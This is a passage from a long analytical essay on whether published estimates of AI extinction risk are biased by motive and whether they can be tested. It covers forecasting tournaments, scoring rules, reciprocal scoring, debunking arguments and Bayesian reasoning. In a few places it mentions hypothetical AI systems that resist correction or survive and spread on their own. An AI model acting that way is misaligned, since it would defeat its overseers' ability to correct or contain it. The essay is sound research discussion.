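| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

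Selection probably matters more here than persuasion. The audience started 34 points above the average of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, although differences in wording and timing explain some of the gap. An hour with one of the most pessimistic people in the field then added only six points.

The relationship between familiarity and worry differed from the one Field found. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject were no more or less worried than the rest of the audience. Afterwards they were less worried than the newcomers, whose worry had risen. Hardly anyone attends a talk with that title unless they already take the danger seriously, so this doesn't refute Field, but it shows that the relationship between knowledge and worry can depend on which group researchers survey.

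The newcomers may have raised their estimates because they heard arguments that were new to them, which would be ordinary learning. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, though the poll was anonymous. A second audience that heard an equally good sceptic would have helped to separate these explanations, as would another poll a month later. Soares also had an obvious interest in the outcome, since he was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. His interest is a reason to repeat the event with a different speaker, which anyone could do, but not a reason to ignore the numbers.

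### Where the arguments diverge on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze how guests defended their views in Lex Fridman podcast interviews from 2018 to March 2026. The models broke each guest's argument into premises and sorted them into five types, including claims about current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments. Two people checked 200 of the arguments and found no invented content.

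On existential risk, the models extracted 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions and compared them in pairs. Of the basic points of disagreement, 40% were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% were claims about current facts, and 11% were value judgments. Claims about causes and forecasts were more common among the disagreements than among the premises in general, while claims about current facts were less common, since they made up 39% of the premises.

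LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) estimates are near opposite ends of the range, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether other AI systems could help people recover from a serious failure.

The fact that people are arguing about how the world works, and not about their interests, does not show that the disagreement is honest. If Kunda is right, a researcher with a stake in AI risk would offer claims about causes and forecasts, just as an impartial one would. Evidence for these claims is the hardest to get, which leaves the most room for motives to have an effect. Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why speakers argue as they do, and they note that what people say in public may differ from the private reasoning that led them to an opinion.

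Their results count against the idea that the two camps simply value different things, at least among the podcast's guests. They also found that arguments for pessimistic conclusions were slightly longer than those for optimistic ones, averaging 5.9 premises against 5.5. That fits the concerned group's greater trust in arguments with many steps, but it also fits the reply that people who predict something unprecedented have more to explain.

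### Jacob Coxon's shares

Financial motives should be the easiest to investigate, because we can often find out who has money at stake and when they give it up. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several critics repeated the charge that warnings of extinction work as advertising. They include Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, and Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour adds that the pitch is aimed at investors as well as customers, on the reasoning that work that could end humanity must deserve unprecedented investment.

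Coxon's case does not fit this theory well. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Leaving then was financially costly because, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his accusations covered that company too.

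Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but hardly any evidence that he is right, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. It also doesn't rule out motives other than money, such as wanting to belong to a group, to feel that his work matters, or to be admired for his courage. We can learn little from the case about how money affected his judgment, because he gave no probability before or after he resigned that we could compare.

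His resignation is also a single case that became famous because it was unusual. Employees who decided the risk was small and stayed until their shares vested did not make the news, and neither did those who were worried but kept quiet. To learn whether money biases estimates, we would need to know about all of them.

Hubinger's case is harder to interpret because he gave his figure while still working at Anthropic, and such warnings could either help or hurt the company. Once the companies' shares are publicly traded, researchers could track share prices around prominent warnings to see which effect is larger. According to International Business Times Australia, Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may know more or have more at stake, but they may also have joined earlier, when the company attracted mainly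 people who were already worried.

In posts quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear privately. If so, some people inside the companies understate their worry in public rather than exaggerating it as advertising. However, he named nobody, and a researcher known to be worried may hear more private fears than others do.

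Some critics do not think the insiders are lying. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that technology companies promoted a myth of brilliant men creating machines too complex for the rest of us to understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. This objection is more serious than the one about marketing because it describes motivated reasoning, and someone who sincerely believed the myth might well give up his shares. But the essay gives no way to distinguish people who believe the myth because it flatters them from people who have good reasons to be afraid.

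Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, rejects Coxon's forecast of extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but he also defends Coxon against false claims about his career and politics. He thinks that after about three years at the two companies, Coxon can testify to what many people there believe. That seems right, though it doesn't settle whether their beliefs are correct. Talking Points Memo makes the related point that "they're just trying to scare us" is too easy an answer for people who already distrust the industry.

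### A study that could isolate motive

To isolate motive, researchers would have to change what people have at stake while keeping their information and the people around them the same. None of the studies above did this. The tournament and the collaboration exposed people to new arguments but did not change what they had at stake. Field randomly assigned information, and the Harvard event gave everyone the same talk. Coxon's stake changed, but nobody had recorded his estimate beforehand.

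Klein and Kunda's history quiz suggests a better design. Suppose a foundation offers a year's funding in either AI safety or another field, such as medical software, to people who would accept either. It assigns each person a field by lottery and tells them the result. Before starting work or meeting their new colleagues, each person sits alone, reads the same evidence about AI risk, and privately states a probability. The lottery should make the two groups alike on average, so if the AI safety group gave clearly higher estimates, the most likely reason would be that they now had a stake in the danger being real.

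To help measure conformity and signalling, the researchers could ask the same people again after a year, once privately and once in front of colleagues. If the AI safety group's private estimate rose from 6% before starting work to 11% a year later, while the other group stayed at 6%, something about working in the field would have caused the rise. It might be partly conformity and partly better information, so the researchers would have to give the other group the same reading during the year to narrow it down. If the AI safety group then said 15% in front of colleagues, the extra four points would look like signalling.

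A similar experiment could test for bias towards low estimates by offering people a year's work at a company that builds AI models. It would need several hundred participants because individual estimates vary so much. A year of work or funding is also a much smaller stake than a career or a fortune in shares, so finding no effect would not rule out bias among the people with the most to gain or lose.

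No published study appears to have isolated the effect of motive on estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has proposed studying how social factors and personality influence people's estimates, which would be useful but would not isolate that effect unless the research also varied what people had at stake.

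## Whether estimates of extinction risk can be checked against results

Nobody has measured how far motives have shifted estimates of AI risk. That would matter less if comparing the estimates with results revealed the errors, as a year of weather records can show that a forecaster exaggerates the chance of rain. The critics' third premise is that extinction forecasts can't be corrected this way. This is true of forecasts about whether AI will kill everyone, but forecasters also make smaller predictions about AI, and some of those can already be checked.

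### Grading a probability

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *logarithmic score*, written as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both scores.

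| Outcome | Brier, 70% forecast | Brier, 90% forecast | Log, 70% forecast | Log, 90% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Dry | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| Average if the true chance is 70% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The second forecaster does better on a rainy day, but over many days when the true chance of rain is 70%, the first does better on both scores. Under either scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

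Forecasts of rare events are harder to grade. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%. The event will almost certainly not happen, and the exaggeration will then worsen the forecaster's log score by only 0.01 and Brier score by only 0.0001. Whether it happens to rain on a single day affects a weather forecaster's score far more.

### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

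In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it can be to detect exaggerated estimates of small risks in a good forecasting record. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always knows and states the true probability. Another forecaster, G, also knows the true probability but states 1% whenever it is lower than that. F and G answer different sets of questions, and in each set the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

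Narayanan and Kapoor consider two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, defined so that F is better. They calculate that F would need to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of a better-looking record than G.

Their reasoning works for any floor ε (here 0.01). F and G use different rules only on questions whose true probabilities are below the floor, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those questions, F's average advantage is proportional to ε on the log score and to ε² on the Brier score. Averaged over all the questions, the advantage shrinks to the order of ε² and ε³ respectively. Luck moves each forecaster's average score by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of questions. The advantage stands out only once 1/√N is smaller than it, so N has to be around 1/ε⁴ for the log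 score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

These formulas leave out constants, but including them gives about two billion and two trillion questions, so the orders of magnitude are roughly right. The conclusion follows from the set-up. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that if a forecaster systematically overestimates tail risks, "it is simply empirically undetectable".

### What changes if both answer the same questions

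That inference is too strong, because most of the luck in the comparison comes from giving F and G different questions. Forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G would then answer 99% of them identically, and luck on those would cancel out exactly. The following calculation, which is not in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is an approximation that works best when ε is small.

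Take a question whose true probability p is below ε. If the event does not happen, F beats G on the log score by about ε − p. If it does happen, F loses to G by ln(ε/p). F's expected advantage on the question is therefore about

(ε − p) − p × ln(ε/p)

If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and ε, the first part averages ε/2 and the second ε/4, so the advantage is the difference, ε/4 per question. The variance comes almost entirely from the rare cases where the event happens. It equals the average of p × [ln(ε/p)]², which is also ε/4.

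After N such questions, F's total lead has a mean of Nε/4 and a standard deviation of √(Nε/4). For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the mean has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

Nε/4 = 1.645 × √(Nε/4), so N = 4 × 1.645²/ε ≈ 11/ε

With ε at 1%, that is about 1,100 questions. If the true probabilities range from 0 to 1 instead, only one question in a hundred is below the floor, so the number rises to about 11/ε², or 110,000. For the Brier score, the same method gives an average advantage of ε²/3 and a variance of ε³/3 on questions below the floor, so the number of questions is about 8/ε in the first case and 8/ε² in the second.

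| Set-up, with a floor of 1% | Questions needed, log score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | About 2 billion | About 2 trillion |
| Same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |
| Same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1% | About 1,100 | About 800 |

The bottom row is the roughest estimate because the calculation assumes F's lead follows a bell curve, and only about five of the events would happen. Still, the number of questions needed falls from billions or trillions to about a thousand, even though G exaggerates just as much.

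We can also detect G's error without comparing G with F. If G's figure were right, we should expect 11 of 1,100 events to which G gave 1% to happen. On average only five or six would, because the true probabilities average 0.5%.

If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 comparable, independent events and none happens, that is reasonable evidence that the figure is too high. If 1% were right, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testing smaller probabilities takes proportionally more events, about 3,000 for a stated 0.1%. If 300 questions are all about whether one war breaks out, they aren't independent, and a year of peace is closer to one non-event than to 300.

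### One extinction forecast is not 300 forecasts

These calculations show that enough suitable questions can reveal whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates small risks. They can't establish whether a particular forecast of extinction is right, because no one can observe 300 comparable centuries and count how many end in extinction caused by AI.

Surviving one century would tell us surprisingly little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration were right at 0.1% and that the concerned group was right at 25%. If humanity survives to 2100, the probability that the sceptics were right rises to

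0.999 / (0.999 + 0.75) = 0.57

It moves from 50% to only 57%, because a 25% risk would also leave humanity alive three times out of four.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against trusting extinction estimates from whoever has done best on other questions, because they think AI extinction has too little in common with anything forecasters have a record on. They give the example of a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record would not make the announcement credible, since the two subjects are so different.

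That argument is stronger than the one about F and G because more questions do not solve it. A thousand accurate forecasts about unlikely election results would show that someone handles small probabilities well in elections, but whether that skill extends to AI would still be a matter of judgment. The best available test is accuracy on questions closer to AI extinction risk.

### How the tournament's AI questions turned out

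By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. Four of the 38 questions were about AI progress. Three of these were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

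| Question | Probability superforecasters gave to what happened | Probability domain experts gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off on every question. Rapid improvement in language models explains all four results, so they are far from independent. We therefore can't multiply the ratios between the columns, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If we treat the results as a single surprise, they favour that view by a factor of only two to four.

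The experts' advantage disappeared on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. People who work on a technology may generally expect faster change, in which case the experts' success on AI was partly luck.

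Across all the questions that have resolved, the superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, a result that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* calls "overall performance parity". This weakens an argument Narayanan and Kapoor made in 2024. They wrote that if we give the tournament's risk estimates any weight, we should prefer those of the superforecasters, because earlier research had found that subject experts forecast less well.

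The institute also checked whether participants who forecast more accurately gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither sceptics nor worried researchers can therefore cite the best forecasters' records as evidence for their view. But with only 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a weak relationship.

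The participants did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. This is a problem for using such records to judge extinction forecasts, because a rule that assumes no change will keep scoring well until something unprecedented happens.

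More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the log penalty will be 4.6 for the superforecasters and 2.4 for the experts; if not, it will be 0.01 for the superforecasters and 0.09 for the experts.

### More recent forecasts

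Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found a similar pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and according to Todd, what they said would happen in six months mostly took between six and 18. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so the results suit his position, but he also judged his own predictions too slow.

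These results can be used to check forecasts of AI timelines, but not forecasts of how likely a catastrophe is once advanced AI exists, which is where the sceptics and the concerned group differ most. A forecaster who thinks that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely should still give a higher p(doom) now than before.

Forecasts about how governments respond can also be checked, though not always easily. In the 2026 expert panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this did not count because the models had already been released, so anyone who expected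 governments to intervene was right about the kind of event but has not yet been credited with a correct forecast.

Another panel question is about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert forecast was $25 billion if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's 2026 figure will be public, but nobody will know which forecast to compare it with until it is clear how fast AI progressed, and the forecast for the other scenario will never be tested.

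Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of this kind, as long as the outcome is clear and meaningful. They cite a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, where over 1,300 people put the chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040 at 96%. They agreed with the number, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, but thought exam results were a poor guide to how AI would affect the world. In the preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they disclose that Narayanan advises the 2026 panel and considers it extremely valuable. They object to extending the exercise to extinction.

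### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal scoring* is a way to reward forecasters when no result will arrive in time. The organizer divides people with good forecasting records into groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to another group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can settle, such as how many people a policy would save or how many will die in pandemics over the next century.

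Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, illustrate the incentive. They win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. They would win if they all lazily said zero, all found 100 million in a quick search, or all did serious modelling and arrived at 500 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that it leads everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that the accurate answer then becomes the natural one to converge on, because everyone expects the others to aim for it.

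In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested a method of scoring forecasts against those of superforecasters. They used ten questions, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, that had answers by the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In the first group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to what happened won $100 each. The second group competed for the same prizes, but their scores depended on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third group, the winners were chosen at random.

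The method works for short-term questions. On the main measure, people predicting the superforecasters' forecasts were as accurate as those predicting events, with median scores of −0.52 and −0.53 (lower is better), against −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people considered possible, they did slightly worse than those predicting events (−0.51 against −0.61) but still better than the lottery group.

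It is less clear that rewarding forecasters for matching another group's forecasts encourages accuracy on extinction questions. The superforecasters in the experiment were competing for a prize based on real outcomes, so anyone trying to match them had good reason to aim for the truth. In an extinction tournament, neither group's forecasts will be checked against an outcome, and each group may aim for what it thinks the other will say.

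The mathematical model in the paper has a similar limitation. It assumes that each forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and reports a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from others. If everyone has independent and unbiased information and nothing else to go on, her best guess about the others is her own estimate, so she reports it honestly. But suppose she thinks the risk is 10% and has seen that the last tournament's superforecasters gave 0.38%. If she expects the same again and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will report

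(10 + 3 × 0.38) / 4 = 2.8%

The organizer would record 2.8% and never learn that she believed 10%. If the published figure had been 30%, the organizer would have recorded 25% for the same belief. Forecasters can therefore sustain a convention that is higher or lower than what they believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear this will happen in future tournaments.

Karger and colleagues discuss several of the method's weaknesses, including bias, laziness and cheating. Another is that a forecaster who has read an article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group is unlikely to have seen it. They propose using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the probability that none of them does is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams wouldn't help with confidential evidence from inside an AI company, which any number of outsiders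 would have almost no chance of finding.

Reciprocal scoring has not yet made forecasters agree about extinction, since estimates in the 2022 tournament remained extremely far apart. Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, but being good at predicting real events was not associated with higher or lower estimates. This gives some reason for caution about the method, because if skill at predicting other people's forecasts were a good substitute for skill at predicting events, we would expect the two groups' risk estimates to be more alike.

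The method's supporters do not claim that it solves the problem of distant forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead. They argue that even this could save a great many lives.

### A ladder of smaller disasters

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. According to the institute, several models search the web each week, choose their own sources, and submit probabilities with a short explanation. They also forecast how the risks would change if AI improved faster or more slowly than expected.

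The questions Harford describes range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. When he wrote, the models' estimates of the chance that AI would kill roughly a billion people were under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Their estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2050 was 8.5%. He sees an advantage in including smaller losses, because people can observe them and may learn something about the larger ones.

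The design makes some of the earlier arithmetic more practical because AI models don't get tired. An organizer could ask them about thousands of unlikely events and find out within a few years whether events they give a 1% chance happen 1% of the time. They already have a record on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* states its conclusion in its title. Preliminary rankings on that test typically appear about ten days after a system's first forecasts, so the result is good evidence of skill over days and weeks, but not over decades.

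The models' independence is also limited because they draw on what people have published about AI risk, including its mistakes. For example, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's own launch announcement, says that Amodei gave a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. He actually gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A model that relied on such a page would repeat the error in its own numerical forecast.

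Even perfectly calibrated forecasts of small disasters would have to be extrapolated a long way to cover the largest ones. Going from a thousand deaths to a billion takes six tenfold steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with at least a thousand deaths in a given period. If each step makes a disaster ten times less likely, the chance of at least a billion deaths is one in 10 million. If each step makes it only three times less likely, the chance is about one in 7,300. Records of small disasters could show how quickly the probability falls over the lower steps, as records of small impacts do for asteroids.

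The same physics governs asteroid impacts of every size, but the largest AI disasters may come about differently from the small ones. A faulty system can crash a power grid without trying to defeat anyone, whereas the catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument involves systems that resist correction. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that we can learn little about such systems from a record of small accidents. More small AI disasters could even lower the risk of extinction, because one that kills thousands might lead governments to adopt rules that prevent a worse one. Estimates extrapolated from small disasters could therefore also be too high.

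Forecasts of smaller disasters are still worth checking, because doing so can expose mistakes in the reasoning behind forecasts of extinction. In the 2026 panel, experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters a 70% chance, that AI will cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such a disaster, if it happens, will happen by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% to 18% by that year. Several such disasters before then would suggest that both groups had underestimated how easily AI causes serious harm, but would not show how much to change a forecast of extinction.

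The forecast closest to the dispute is the 2023 collaboration's question about whether METR or a similar group will find by 2030 that an AI system can survive and spread on its own. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the sceptics gave this a chance of about 1%. They also said in advance that if it happened, they would raise their probability of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. This tenfold increase in response to a public result would still leave them far below the concerned group's 25%.

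## What follows if the estimates are shaped by motive

If the critics' first three premises hold, the estimates rest on judgment, motives have influenced them, and no feedback has corrected them. The fourth premise is that such estimates give no good reason to believe that AI threatens humanity's existence. Philosophers have studied this kind of inference for decades, mostly in arguments about morality and religion.

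### The debunking argument

A *debunking argument* attacks a belief by explaining where it came from. If someone would have held a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is no evidence for it. A thermometer stuck at 20°C shows 20 in warm and cold rooms, so nobody can learn the temperature from it.

Learning that a researcher raised her p(doom) to please her friends removes a reason to believe her number, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Philosophers call this an *undercutting* defeater, as distinct from a *rebutting* defeater, which is evidence that a belief is false. If you believe a room is at 20°C because a thermometer says so, finding out that the thermometer is stuck undercuts your belief, though the room may still be at 20°C, while a reading of 14°C from a working thermometer rebuts it. Outsiders who discard the researcher's number should return to the probability they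 would have assigned without it, which need not be zero.

Explaining a belief is not always a criticism of it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief.

According to one theory, Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. The philosopher Guy Kahane points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that even if this were true, anyone who wanted to reject those views would have to find flaws in Marx's reasons. He complains that writers often start with a surprising guess about the source of a view, treat the guess as established, and then declare the view discredited. Critics of AI risk do the same if they dismiss a warning as worthless just because it could help someone's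 share price. Nobody has yet isolated the effect of motive on the estimates.

Debunking works best when the way people form a belief has no connection to the truth. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* describes how some philosophers apply this argument to ethics. They argue that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs without regard to any objective moral facts, so it would be a "sheer coincidence" if the two matched. The argument doesn't apply to eyesight, which helped our ancestors survive by being mostly accurate. Feedback connects a weather forecaster's judgment to the truth in a similar way. Someone forecasting extinction gets no such feedback, so her estimate can only be as good as her reasons for it.

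A forecaster's reasons for her estimate don't get worse because she also has a motive for it. Suppose she would have believed the risk was high anyway, because all her friends do, but has also found a sound argument for it. Her belief is no evidence to someone who knows only that she holds it, but anyone who can follow the argument still has good reason to accept it.

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, helped prove the theorem about agents keeping their options open. He also puts the chance that advanced AI causes extinction or derails civilisation at about one in three, which he called an intuitive assessment, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026). Evidence that he wanted to be alarmed would be a reason to discount that estimate, but not to doubt the theorem.

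The fourth premise also treats a biased number as if it were a random one. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is still useful to someone who knows about the error. If working in AI safety inflated estimates fivefold, a researcher's estimate of 10% would imply a risk of 2%. Nobody knows the size or even the direction of the correction, so the estimates are much less useful than they look. This conclusion is weaker than the critics' premise, which holds only if the researchers would have given the same numbers whatever the true risk was.

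### What an alarm is worth to an outsider

Most people can't assess the technical arguments, so they have to decide how much to trust the people who can. Shendruk objects that accepting a famous expert's p(doom) means trusting the source rather than a method. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events.

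Bayes' rule shows how much an expert's alarm should change an outsider's mind. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the risk from AI is high, and that experts would sound the alarm 90% of the time if it were. The value of their alarm then depends on how often they would sound it if the risk were low. If they would do so only 10% of the time, her probability after hearing it is

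(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.32

| Chance of an alarm if the risk is high | Chance of an alarm if the risk is low | Her probability after hearing the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 90% | 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 5% |

A motive to exaggerate makes forecasters more likely to raise the alarm even when the risk is low. If they would raise it 90% of the time when the risk is high and 60% of the time when it is low, the alarm is weak evidence of high risk. If they would raise it 90% of the time in both cases, it is no evidence.

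In practice she won't know how strong the motive is. Suppose she thinks the experts are equally likely to be honest, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, or biased, with a rate of 90%. After hearing the alarm, her estimate should be 9%, not the roughly 18% she would get by averaging the 32% and 5% from the two cases. Biased experts sound the alarm far more often than honest ones, so hearing it should make her think the experts are more likely to be biased and give the 5% more weight.

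An expert's estimate can be unreliable even when no motive has shaped it. Talking Points Memo agrees with Gary Marcus that most AI insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. An AI researcher who knows nothing about biology may be equally worried about engineered viruses whether they are easy or impossible to make. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people treat the warnings as either true or a trick, and overlook the possibility that they are "sincere but simply wrong".

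People also disagree about what would make a company's staff sound the alarm. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that the most extreme concern often comes from the people building the technology. Some take this as proof that the danger is serious, while others suspect that industry leaders want an excuse to slow their enormous spending. The two groups would put different figures in the middle column for the same fact.

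Costly actions can be better evidence than words. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. Suppose a company would do this 30% of the time if a model had a serious safety problem and 3% of the time if it did not. An outsider who started at 5% should then raise her estimate to 34%, slightly higher than after the honest experts' alarm, even though companies would usually release the model in either case. But her estimate is only about whether this particular model has a serious safety problem, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will cause extinction.

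### When ten experts count as one

If ten experts with the 10% false-alarm rate reached their views independently and all sounded the alarm, the outsider should be almost certain that the risk is high. Even with a false-alarm rate of 60%, ten independent alarms would raise her probability of high risk from 5% to 75%, because all ten would be unlikely to be wrong at once.

But suppose one expert studied the question and the other nine trusted him. Their ten alarms then give her no more evidence than his alone, and her estimate should go no higher than 32%. A shared motive has a similar effect. If there is a 60% chance that their community's culture would lead all ten to sound the alarm when the risk is low, hearing all ten is no better than hearing one, and her estimate should go no higher than 7%.

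Real experts are somewhere in between. Hinton's 10–20% already takes other people's opinions into account, so someone who counts both his figure and theirs counts some opinions twice.

In September 2026, 42 British mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president to say how worried they were about the speed of AI development, according to Green's *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026). They hoped nobody could dismiss their testimony as hype. Green argues that mathematicians can see the reasons for concern independently of the AI companies. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but wasn't eligible to sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

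Leaving out people with industry ties makes it less likely that money explains the alarm. The 42 signatories still don't count as 42 independent opinions, because they share a profession and signed the same text. Mathematicians can most directly observe how quickly AI has improved at mathematics. This is good evidence about the pace of progress, but concluding that AI could cause extinction requires other evidence.

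### Reassurance needs the same test

The same arithmetic applies to an expert who says the risk is negligible. Suppose experts would say so 90% of the time if the risk were low. If they would say so only 10% of the time if the risk were high, the outsider's estimate should fall from 5% to 0.6%. If pride in their work or the wish to avoid regulation would make them say so 60% of the time even if the risk were high, the estimate should fall only to 3.4%. If they would say so 90% of the time whether the risk was high or low, the estimate should stay at 5%.

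Low estimates also depend on judgment. A commenter on *ai might kill everyone*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in 10 million. The commenter noted that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a risk of one in 100,000 per decade. The lifespans come from fossils, but it takes judgment to apply them to a decade in which humans may build machines smarter than themselves.

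The philosopher Carissa Véliz is sceptical about all such predictions. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she calls them "wishful", meaning that what we want influences what we expect, and says they vary so much "because we are clueless". Yet she also thinks the superforecasters, who gave 0.38% for extinction, are probably closer to the truth than a group that gave 30.5% for an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. If we are clueless, it is hard to see the basis for that preference, though the slip is natural because giving a low number feels like making no claim.

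Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often we can rationally keep a disputed belief by attributing bias to those who disagree. As his title suggests, we may be biased too. A critic who rejects every high estimate because of the motives behind it, and then settles on 0.01%, has to explain why that estimate can't be rejected on the same grounds.

### Who has to prove their case?

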